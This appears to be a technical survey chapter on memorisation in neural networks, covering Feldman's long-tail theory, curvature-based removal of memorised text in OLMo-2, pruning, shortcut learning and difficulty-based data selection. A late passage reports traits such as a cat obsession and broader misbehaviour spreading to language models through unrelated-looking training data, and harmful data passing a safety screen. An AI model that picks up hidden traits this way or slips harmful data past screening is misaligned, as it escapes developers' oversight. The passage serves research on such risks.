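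Taheri and colleagues also report a result that casts doubt on what the score measures. Performance got worse when they separated good tokens from bad at a score of zero, the natural threshold because it divides tokens that became easier to predict from those that became harder. Yet they advise starting from the share of tokens with positive scores, which was 67% in their data and very close to the 70% that worked best. This advice is hard to reconcile with the result, and they say that finding better ways to identify high-quality tokens is an open problem.

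A token can score badly without being misleading. The original model may already predict it almost perfectly, which leaves no room for improvement and puts its score near zero. Or the token may belong to a correct but rare fact, such as the name of a minor composer, that appears nowhere in the separate data. The copy then can't learn the name, so the score stays low and the method trains the model not to produce it. With later-layer forgetting, the model at least learns a rare example again in the next generation, whereas this method trains against it until the end.

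## What useful ability is lost when memorised material is removed

A language model that loses every rare item it has memorised, such as a minor composer's name, can lose a lot of accuracy in total, even though each item adds so little to the average that a developer might accept losing it. Feldman worked out the size of this total loss for classifiers. A class such as "cat" contains many kinds of picture, including tabbies, hairless cats, cats seen from behind and cats half hidden by leaves. A few kinds are common, and the rest form a long tail, each appearing once or twice in the data or not at all.

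### Why rare examples are worth memorising

A classifier often can't recognise a rare kind of photograph until it has trained on at least one example. Many kinds appear exactly once in a dataset. The model can't infer the right label for such a photograph from the others, so it can learn the label only by memorising that example.

Whether memorising a single example helps the model with new photographs depends on how rare that kind of photograph is. If roughly one photograph in n shows a cat from behind, where n is the size of the training set, more of them will appear, and the memorised one helps the model recognise them. If the kind is so rare that nobody will ever photograph another, memorising it gains nothing. A single example doesn't show which case applies, so a learner has to memorise both kinds to get the best expected accuracy.

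Feldman turns this into a bound on the expected error:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ · (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a kind, E averages over the possible frequencies, and τ is the expected frequency of a kind that has turned up exactly once.

Suppose the developer has 1,000 photographs. They are drawn from a population that includes 100 uncommon kinds, each making up one in 1,000 of all photographs, and 1,000 very rare kinds, each making up one in 100,000. On average, about 37 of the uncommon kinds and 10 of the very rare ones will appear exactly once. These 47 kinds have an average frequency of about 0.79 in 1,000 and together make up about 3.7% of all photographs, so a model that memorises none of them loses up to 3.7 percentage points of accuracy on new photographs. Nearly all of that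 loss comes from the 37 uncommon kinds, but the developer can't tell them from the 10 very rare ones because each appears only once.

Feldman considers a dataset of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind in the dataset. A model that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible model, which is about 15% when there are ten classes.

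The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If one tabby is labelled "chair", the model can learn the right answer from hundreds of other tabbies, so it doesn't need to memorise the wrong label and may do worse if it does. But if the only hairless cat in the data is labelled "chair", no similar example shows that the label is wrong. As long as labels on such rare examples are more likely right than wrong, the best policy is to learn them. Even an ideal learner would therefore memorise some wrong labels, and a removal method that spares all rare examples would leave these in place.

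Limiting memorisation reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. Feldman considers a learner whose memorisation score can't exceed one half on any example. With 50,000 examples of 5,000 kinds, the limit lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points. With only 10,000 examples of the same number of kinds, it lowers accuracy by 3.5 points. If two groups of people contribute to one dataset in these proportions, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy.

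These figures depend on the assumption that the model can't work out a rare kind's label from the other examples. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how closely such theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

### Training without the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on real photographs. They removed every training example above a given memorisation score, trained new networks on the rest, and compared them with networks trained after removing the same number of examples at random. Untraining aims to match a network retrained without the removed examples, so the experiment shows what useful ability would be lost even if removal were perfect.

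On ImageNet, removing the 32% of examples with memorisation scores of at least 0.3 lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number were removed at random. This modest difference is a net effect, because some of the removed examples were mislabelled and removing those should have raised accuracy.

They also looked for the pairs of photographs that the theory predicts, in which a memorised training example helps the model classify one similar test photograph. The influence of a training example on a test photograph is how much including the example in training raises the chance of classifying the test photograph correctly. In CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 same-class pairs in which the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test photographs, and 774 of these depended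 on a single training example.

They then retrained without the training half of the pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000 examples:

| Tested on | All training examples | Without the influential ones |
|---|---|---|
| All test photographs | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 dependent ones | 72.14% | 45.38% |

Some drop in accuracy on the 888 photographs was to be expected, because the researchers had picked them for their dependence on the removed examples. It is more telling that removing about 2% of the training data lowered overall accuracy by 2.5 points, and that nearly all of the loss fell on the 888. A developer who looked only at the average would not learn that accuracy on this group had fallen by 27 points.

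Part of the effect comes from how CIFAR-100 was collected, because it contains many near-copies and photographs from the same series. Pairs of photographs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always of this kind. Memorising one photograph in such a pair helps on the test but not much in real use. However, more than 80% of the influences were lower, and those pairs mostly showed similar-looking objects in unrelated photographs.

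*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument, suggesting that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

### What compressed networks get wrong

Developers often shrink networks to run them on phones. One method is pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero and resembles one kind of damage Zhou and colleagues used. Pruning is not usually meant to remove memorised examples, but it reduces a network's capacity to hold them. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ImageNet networks at each level of pruning and looked for photographs on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of 30 unpruned networks.

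| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected, of 1,000 | Photographs with a changed answer, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

A class counts as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than the overall accuracy. The test has a 5% false-positive rate, so about 50 classes would count as affected by chance alone, and the 68 in the second row are weak evidence of a real effect. The 372 and 637 are too many to be chance. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were much larger than the gains.

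Hooker and colleagues then asked 85 people to describe 1,230 photographs. The participants, who did not know which photographs had changed answers, judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of those photographs and 9% of the others. They found several objects in 59% of the photographs with changed answers and 40% of the others. The biggest difference was in photographs that require telling apart very similar classes, such as rock crabs and fiddler crabs, which made up 44% of the photographs with changed answers and 9% of the others.

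A changed answer isn't always a loss. If a photograph labelled "paddle" shows both a canoe and a paddle, a pruned network that answers "canoe" has lost nothing useful. Losing the ability to tell two crabs apart is a real loss, though. The pruned networks also coped worse with poor images. Networks with 90% of their weights removed were about 40% less accurate than unpruned networks on photographs with one kind of added noise, and about 8% less accurate on photographs with altered brightness.

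### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Pruning picks weights by size. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), of the AI company Goodfire, instead used the curvature of the loss as a proxy to try to pick out the parts of a network that serve memorisation. The loss is the model's error as a function of its weights, and its curvature measures how sharply the error rises when the weights change in a given direction. Near a minimum of the loss, a change of size s raises the error by about ½hs², where h is the curvature. A change of 0.1 adds about 0.5 to the error if the curvature is 100, but only 0.005 if it is 1.

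Earlier research had found that a model's error on a single memorised example has high curvature. The model relies on precise settings of certain weights to reproduce the example, and fails if those weights change slightly. Examples that a model handles by a general rule are less sensitive to such changes.

A direction in the weights that stores one memorised passage can have high curvature for that passage but low curvature averaged over many. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, each through its own direction. A small change to the weights along one of these directions disrupts only its own passage, so the curvature is 100 for that passage and 0 for the other 999, an average of 0.1. A direction that the model uses for grammar might have a curvature of only 1 for each passage, but its average is also 1, ten times that of the memorised direction. Merullo and colleagues therefore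 remove the directions that have low curvature on average.

The edit changes one weight matrix W at a time:

1. Run a sample of ordinary training text, about 20 million tokens, through the model. Record the activations a that enter the matrix and the gradients g at its output, which measure how sensitive the error is to each output.
2. Average the products to get A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ].
3. Find the eigenvectors of both, which are the independent directions along which inputs and gradients vary. Call the output directions uᵢ, with strengths λᵢ, and the input directions vⱼ, with strengths μⱼ. The pair (i, j) has an approximate curvature of λᵢμⱼ, and the number Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ measures how much W uses that pair.
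4. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total. Set Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest and convert the result back into a weight matrix.

With output strengths of 3 and 1 and input strengths of 4 and 1, the four pairs have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first pair makes up 60% of the total, so a developer who keeps 60% of the curvature removes the other three pairs.

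The approximation in steps 2 and 3, known as K-FAC, makes the method practical to compute. For a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact curvature table has a trillion entries, whereas A and G have two million in total.

### What the edit took from a language model

Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion weights and public training data. They changed two matrices in each of three late layers and kept 60% of the curvature. For the test, they collected passages from the training data that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens, and famous quotations whose last eight tokens it could supply.

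They compared two other methods. BalancedSubnet uses a forget set of memorised passages to learn which weights to switch off. The singular-value edit drops the directions that contribute least to the weight matrix itself, without using curvature. The last column gives perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about ordinary text. A perplexity of 19 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens.

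| Method | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The quotations matter most here, because no method had used them. BalancedSubnet mostly removed text similar to its forget set, while the curvature edit also removed memorised text that nobody had identified. But the singular-value edit did about as well as the curvature edit, so there is little reason to prefer curvature for this model. The evidence for curvature is stronger in a model with one billion weights, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the singular-value edit.

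The edited 7B model then took a range of standard tests:

| Ability | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Removing memorised material lowered the model's accuracy on school-level word problems from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both worked out, in exactly the same words, that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160. Both then wrote the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but the original got 260 and the edited model got 220.

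The edited model still used the method but got the addition wrong. Consistent with this, its accuracy on expressions built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not" rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, while its accuracy on multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%. The 95–106% covers only a selection of reasoning tests, however, and tasks that look like reasoning can still depend on a little arithmetic. Accuracy fell from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects, and from 70.8% to 62.4% on following directions to see whether they lead back to the start.

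Removing memorised material reduced the model's accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy hardly changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive. A direction used to recall one company's chief executive affects very few passages, so on average it looks as flat as one used to recall a memorised web page.

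Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model memorised its sums or computes them through precise structures that little else uses. The edit can remove arithmetic in either case, because low average curvature identifies what the model rarely uses, whether that is a recited licence notice or the ability to add three numbers.

BalancedSubnet did much less damage to these two abilities. The edited model still solved 61.0% of the word problems, and its accuracy on closed-book trivia fell only from 78.0% to 76.6%, compared with 64.8% after the curvature edit. But it often answered memorised prompts by repeating the word "measure", and it lost 18 points on a test of adjective order. A developer who can list the passages to remove might accept those flaws to keep arithmetic and facts. A developer who wants less recitation of every kind has to expect to lose some of both.

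Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the work, suggests training a few desirable abilities back in after the edit. This could also bring back the memorised text, which Merullo and colleagues expect to resurface with further training. They do not claim to have removed it completely. When they started the prompts at different points in a passage, the longest stretch the edited model recited rose on average from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

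*CrispEdit* (2026) uses the same approximation for nearly the opposite purpose. It adds new facts to a language model and confines the changes to low-curvature directions to protect what the model can already do. Given what happened to OLMo-2, anyone who edits a model this way should check its arithmetic and rarer facts as well as its general abilities.

### When the memorised content is bad by construction

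The same edit worked much better on an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained the classifier on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the training photographs, then edited its first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planted wrong labels reproduced | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Correct answer given for those photographs | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new photographs | 67.0% | 71.7% |

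Here the singular-value edit was clearly worse. It also cut the wrong labels to 3.5%, but reached only 67.8% on new photographs.

The proxy worked because the researchers had made most of the memorised content bad. A random label is no use for classifying any other photograph, so removing it does no harm and lets the network rely on what it learned from the other examples. But nobody had planted anything in OLMo-2, and its flat directions held whatever was needed for rare cases, some of it unwanted and some of it useful.

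Even the classifier may have lost some useful ability that its result doesn't show. The same network trained on clean labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered less than half of the difference. The photographs with correct labels must also have included some rare kinds, and accuracy on those could have fallen while the average rose, as with Feldman and Zhang's 888 photographs.

The method's main attraction is that computing the curvature requires no examples of memorised text, but choosing where to apply the method does require them. Merullo and colleagues tried various combinations of up to three layers, keeping between 60% and 90% of the curvature, and judged the results on passages they already knew the model had memorised. They hope that a better understanding will make this testing unnecessary. A developer can collect memorised passages by prompting the model with its training data,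 but she has no similar automatic test for a tendency such as manipulation.

Curvature is also better at describing whole models than at picking out single examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured curvature in image generators with respect to the image instead of the weights. When a gap appeared between the curvature on training images and the curvature on other images, the generator was starting to memorise. But the curvature at an individual image did not reflect how many copies of it were in the training data.

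### Memorisation that leaves reasoning intact

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Reason to Rote* that memorising wrong answers often doesn't damage a model's reasoning. This weakens the case for accepting collateral loss to remove them. They trained a small language model from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had an answer with every digit wrong. By the end of training, the model reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still got nearly all new sums right. Researchers call this benign memorisation.

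The model learned to add before it memorised the wrong labels. About 4,000 steps into training, it gave the correct answer to almost all of the sums with wrong labels, although it had never been shown those answers. It later switched to the wrong answers but went on computing the right ones internally. When Du and colleagues read off its provisional first digit at the second-to-last layer, the digit was correct for about half of these sums and matched the memorised answer for about 10%. At the last layer, the digit was almost always the memorised one.

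A second experiment used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers. A model has to identify the mentor to reason out the answer, but it could in principle recite a memorised answer without doing so. Yet when Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the model's activations, the model also got worse at reciting the wrong answers. Memorisation depended on the same mechanisms as reasoning, so the researchers warn that attempts to reduce it could harm reasoning.

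Du and colleagues also found a way to separate memorisation from arithmetic in the addition model. They copied neuron activations from a version saved before memorisation began into the finished model, which suppressed most of the memorised answers and left performance on new sums almost unchanged. So arithmetic can survive a removal that is selective enough, though this one required an earlier copy of the model. The models were also tiny and did nothing else, and Du and colleagues expect reasoning to collapse eventually as the share of wrong answers grows.

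Benign memorisation also weakens the case for removal. If a memorised wrong answer doesn't affect the model's other answers, deleting it won't improve them. The developer then needs another reason to delete it, such as protecting privacy when the memorised item is somebody's address.

However, memorising wrong labels can lower accuracy when there are many of them, according to the 2025 survey. In Merullo and colleagues' classifier, accuracy fell by about ten points when 10% of the labels were wrong. Some of that drop came from having fewer correct labels to learn from, but the edit restored almost five points without new data, so memorising the wrong labels probably caused at least that much of the drop.

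### Limiting memorisation during training

Developers can train a model so that memorised material is easier to remove later. Maini and colleagues do this with example-tied dropout, which gives each example its own neurons. Merullo and colleagues found that weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero during training, has a similar but weaker effect. In their image classifiers, more weight decay generally separated the directions active on memorised photographs more sharply from those active on other photographs.

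She can also stop training before the model has memorised much. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects model merging, in which developers combine the weights of several specialised models into one, for example by averaging them. They fine-tuned copies of an image model on eight tasks and copies of a language model on seven, for between 2 and 2,048 steps, then merged the copies of each model.

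Longer training improved the specialised models but made most of the merged ones worse. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the image models' average accuracy on their own tasks rose from 88.4% to 90.0%, while the accuracy of models merged by three common methods fell by about 3 points. The language models' accuracy rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, while that of the merged language models fell by between 2.4 and 4.6 points. Plain averaging was the only method that didn't produce worse models after longer training, but its models were less accurate than the other methods' throughout.

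Horoi and colleagues ranked the training examples by difficulty, using EL2N scores, to see what had gone wrong when they merged the models. A small number of difficult examples dominated the later stages of training. Merging erased most of what the models had learned about these examples, but the merged model still classified the easy ones correctly. The weight changes that stored the difficult examples also interfered with one another during merging.

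Merging therefore also removes memorised material without anyone choosing what should go. Since a merged model would lose most of the difficult examples anyway, Horoi and colleagues recommend stopping training early for models that will be merged, at a point that depends on the task. For a specialised model used on its own, stopping at 256 steps would have lowered its score by 1.6 points on the image tasks and 3.7 on the language tasks.

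## Undesirable behaviour that is easy to learn

Some undesirable behaviour is among the first things a model learns, so stopping training early can't prevent it. Difficulty is then a misleading proxy, because the easy examples teach the behaviour and the difficult ones counteract it.

### Cows and grass

Suppose the developer trains a classifier on 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. Of the cows, 475 stand on grass and 25 on a beach. Of the camels, 475 stand on sand and 25 on grass. A model that ignores the animal and answers "cow" when it detects grass and "camel" otherwise gets 950 of the 1,000 right. Grass is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but that the model should not rely on.

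The 50 exceptions are the hardest photographs in the collection for a model that uses this shortcut. It learns them late, if at all, and probably has to memorise them. If the developer removes the hardest 5% as suspected bad data, grass perfectly predicts the label in the remaining 950, and training puts even less pressure on the next model to learn what a cow looks like.

Classifiers sometimes learn to rely on a cue that accompanies their target instead of on the target itself. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that fail to recognise cows on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside a "herd of grazing sheep". Another network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible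 on the scan, and to base its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

Measuring overfitting would not have exposed any of these shortcuts because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, a shortcut works on held-out examples from the same source, whereas an overfitted rule fails on them. If the held-out photographs have the same mix of cows on grass and camels on sand, the grass rule gets 95% of them right too, so training and test accuracy are equal. The rule fails only on photographs that differ systematically from the training data, such as a set in which half the cows stand on sand. Collecting more photographs in the same way rarely helps, since most of the new cows will be on grass too.

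### Why networks learn the shortcut first

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strongly networks prefer simple features. They stacked handwritten digits with photographs, pairing the digit 0 with cars in one class and the digit 1 with trucks in the other. A network could use either half to tell the classes apart, and one trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. But when the researchers shuffled the digits among the images, the answers of networks trained on the combined images became random. Shuffling the photographs made no difference, so these networks had ignored the photographs completely.

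The preference persisted even when it reduced accuracy. In another experiment, with artificial data, the simplest feature carried no information for 10% of the examples. A model relying on it alone had to guess on those, so its accuracy could be at most 95%. Each of the more complex features was enough for 100%, and networks trained without the simple feature achieved this. When the simple feature was included, networks relied on it alone and stayed at about 95%.

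These datasets are partly artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that there was no general definition of a feature, so researchers built data in which the features are easy to tell apart. On real photographs, the preference is strong but not total. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour is correlated with gender. The network correctly classified 52.5% of the people who did not fit the correlation, whereas one that relied on gender alone would have misclassified nearly all of them.

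Nam and colleagues also found that a correlation between a wanted and an unwanted feature does harm only if the unwanted one is easier to learn. They assigned a colour to each digit and used it in 99% of the handwritten images of that digit. A network trained on these images to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images without the correlation, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on images without it. When they trained a network to name the colour instead, the same correlation did almost no harm.

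In the harmful case, the error on images that followed the correlation fell quickly towards zero. The error on the exceptions rose at first, and began to fall only once the network had almost finished learning the other images. Networks also learn random wrong labels late, so a camel on grass can have the same learning time as a cat labelled "chair".

### Two methods that protect difficult examples

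Nam and colleagues used this order of learning to counteract shortcuts without labelling them. Their method, Learning from Failure, trains two networks side by side:

1. Train the first network to depend on the shortcut. Multiply each example's usual effect on the weights by p^q, where p is the probability the network gives the labelled answer. With q = 0.5, an example with a probability of 0.81 has 90% of its usual effect, and one with 0.04 has 20%. The network therefore concentrates on what it already finds easy.
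2. Train the second network on the same examples, giving each a weight of W = L₁/(L₁ + L₂), where L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' errors on it.
3. Keep the second network and discard the first.

If a cow on grass has errors of 0.1 and 0.4, its weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A cow on a beach with errors of 3 and 1 has a weight of 3/4 = 0.75. The first step is essential. With the full method, accuracy on the coloured digits was 74.0%. When the researchers trained the first network in the ordinary way, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than with no correction.

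Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simpler version:

1. Train an ordinary network and stop early, before it can fit all the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network on all the data, with each of the collected examples repeated a fixed number of times.

They compared the methods by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A group is a combination of label and shortcut, such as waterbirds photographed on land. The four tasks, with their shortcuts in parentheses, were telling waterbirds from landbirds (the background), recognising blond hair (gender), judging how two sentences relate (words such as "not"), and detecting toxic comments (mentions of particular social groups). Only the method in the last row uses the group of every training example.

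| Method | Birds | Hair colour | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO (groups known) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Giving difficult examples more weight helped on every task, but average accuracy was about four points lower with Just Train Twice than with ordinary training.

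The collected examples included many that were not exceptions. Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the collected photographs, compared with 1.2% of all the bird photographs. Even so, the set included 87.5% of all the waterbirds on land. When the researchers replaced each collected photograph with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy only fell from 86.7% to 86.0%. So difficulty had served as a proxy for the group, and it did not matter which individual photographs had been difficult.

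Neither method works without some knowledge of the shortcut. Liu and colleagues chose settings such as the stopping point by checking worst-group accuracy on a small set with known groups. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on birds and 40.6% on hair colour for Just Train Twice, and to 44.1% and 24.4% for Learning from Failure. All four figures are below the table's figures for ordinary training, which used settings chosen with the known groups. The labelled set can be small, since Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with 119 labelled bird photographs.

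Both methods also need fairly reliable labels. A cat labelled "chair" would be among the first network's mistakes, and Just Train Twice would then repeat that example many times.

### Removing the difficult examples that contain the shortcut

*Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) seems to show the opposite, since it weakens shortcuts by removing difficult examples. Mulchandani and Kim scored the CIFAR-10 photographs for difficulty, then drew a line through 100 photographs of one class, 0.2% of the training data. They tested whether the network would assign photographs of another class to that class when those photographs also had the line. The network misclassified almost none of them when the line had been in the 100 easiest training photographs, but nearly all of them when it had been in the 100 hardest.

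The result was similar for language. The researchers added the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 sentence pairs labelled as contradictions and measured accuracy on other pairs that contained the word.

| Where "never" was added in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.42% |
| The 100 easiest contradictions | 55.22% |
| The 100 hardest contradictions | 1.04% |

If a line in the training photographs predicts their class, a network learns to use it early in training. For easy photographs, the network later stops relying on the line because it can classify them by the object they show. In blurred or unusual photographs, the object helps little, so the line remains the easiest way to reduce the error.

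That suggests removing the hard examples that contain the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim trained a network to recognise gender from photographs in which some of the men but none of the women wore glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, while removing the easiest 97% did not help. *Better than Balancing* also reports that a classifier relies less on a shortcut when the examples that contribute most to it are removed.

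Mulchandani and Kim then removed the hardest photographs in each class without using any information about glasses, and this worked too. Overall accuracy did not fall much, though an average can hide losses on rare cases.

### How both results can be true

Whether to keep or remove hard examples depends on how strong the shortcut is. In the bird photographs, about 95% of the birds appear against the matching background. That background makes those photographs easy, so they concentrate in the easier half of the ranking, and the hardest are mostly birds on the wrong background. Just Train Twice repeats these exceptions, whereas removing them would strengthen the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim say that simply removing the hardest examples is not feasible in such cases.

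Glasses are a weaker cue, so photographs that contain them are spread evenly over the ranking. The hardest photographs then include men whose gender the network can hardly predict without relying on their glasses. Removing these photographs takes away most of the benefit of learning the shortcut. Just Train Twice would help little here, because the network's early mistakes no longer separate photographs with glasses from those without.

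Difficulty also depends on which feature the network uses. A blurred cow on grass is difficult to classify by the cow but easy to classify by the grass. Mulchandani and Kim could measure difficulty without the shortcut because they scored the photographs before adding the line. A developer whose data already contain the shortcut measures a mixture of difficulty with and without it. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, found that widely used scores depend largely on the shortcut in such data, and propose scoring the two kinds of difficulty separately.

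When a shortcut is strong, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels to find the examples that contain it and remove the hardest of them. Worst-group accuracy reached 90.9% on birds and 75.9% on sentence pairs. On birds they also evened out the number of photographs per class, which may account for some of the gain. Liu and colleagues report higher figures on both tasks for group DRO, which also uses group labels, although Mulchandani and Kim call their own results state of the art.

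All these methods train a new network, and the same idea is harder to apply to one that is already trained. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks still relied on a rare shortcut after further training without the examples that had taught it, even when this took as many passes through the data as the original training. A method based on estimated influence also failed to remove the shortcut.

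### Difficult preference data

Developers often train language models on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that leaving out the most difficult pairs improved training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

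To measure difficulty, they split the pairs into two halves, trained a model on each half and tested it on the other. They did this three times with different splits and averaged each pair's error:

difficulty = −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Here m measures how much training on other pairs shifted the model towards the preferred answer. If that training had no effect, m is 0 and the difficulty is 0.69. A shift of 1 towards the preferred answer gives a difficulty of 0.31, and the same shift towards the rejected answer gives 1.31. A pair is therefore difficult if the model does not learn its preference from the other pairs.

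Gao and colleagues then trained on only the easier half of a large preference dataset. The win rate is how often a judge model chose the trained model's answer over one from GPT-4 Turbo. The last column gives the win rate corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Model | Pairs used | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | All | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Easier half | 28.9% | 27.1% |
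| Llama 3 8B | All | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Easier half | 25.3% | 24.9% |

Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs were mostly too hard for the model, rather than bad data. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the most difficult 40% of pairs, performance did not recover. Larger models could also use more of the data. On a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to train on was 64% for a model with three billion weights and 81% for one with fourteen billion. A pair that hurts the smaller model and helps the larger one cannot be bad in itself, because its content is the same for both.

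The swapping test is weaker evidence than the comparison of sizes. If a quarter of the difficult pairs were mislabelled, swapping all of them would still introduce more errors than it corrected, so the test can rule out only that most of the pairs were mislabelled. Difficult pairs also did more damage in the dataset known to contain labelling errors, so errors may account for some of the effect. However, swapping only the pairs that a separate model judged to be mislabelled raised Mistral's win rate by only 0.6 points.

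The easier pairs may have taught an unwanted habit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer answers. The table is consistent with this, since correcting for length raises the scores of models trained on all pairs and lowers those of models trained on the easier half. If the preferred answer is usually the longer one, writing more is a shortcut, and the pairs in which a short answer wins are among the difficult ones. A developer worried about manipulation could have a similar problem, because a pair that contrasts an honest argument with a subtly manipulative one is probably hard to learn from.

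### Traits in data that look unrelated

Sometimes no training example shows the unwanted behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who instructed a language model to be obsessed with something, for example cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats. The second model sometimes acquired the obsession and gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

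Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several of OpenAI's models and in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights, so it may not occur with every training method. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Other harmful traits can spread in a similar way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists several studies from 2025 in which training on harmless or unrelated data made models misbehave well outside the subject of the training. Work from 2026 also showed that harmful training data can pass a safety screen.

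Difficulty and memorisation scores are unlikely to help here. If the trait comes from a slight pattern spread over thousands of number sequences, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, and no sequence needs to be harder to learn than the rest. The developer would do better to find out which model produced the data.

### Which way does the proxy point?

Before acting on a score, the developer should ask whether the unwanted behaviour is frequent, simple and rewarded in the training data, or rare and idiosyncratic. The developer can estimate how many training examples a model would get right by behaving in the unwanted way. The grass rule gets 95% right, while calling one particular cat a chair gets a single example right. The developer can also check whether a copy of the model saved early in training already shows the behaviour, because a model learns a strong shortcut long before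 it memorises a wrong label.

| The behaviour in the training data | Example | What to do with the hardest examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, simple and rewarded | Grass as a sign of a cow | Keep them, and perhaps give them more weight |
| Simple, but a weaker cue | Glasses as a sign of a man | Remove those that contain the shortcut |
| Rare and idiosyncratic | A random wrong label | Check them and remove the bad ones |
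| Spread thinly over ordinary-looking data | A trait carried by number sequences | Use something other than difficulty |

Difficulty works best as a proxy in the third row. *Data Pruning* (2026) reports that removing examples from two image datasets in order of their EL2N scores produced models about as good as those produced by an ideal order that removes mislabelled examples first.

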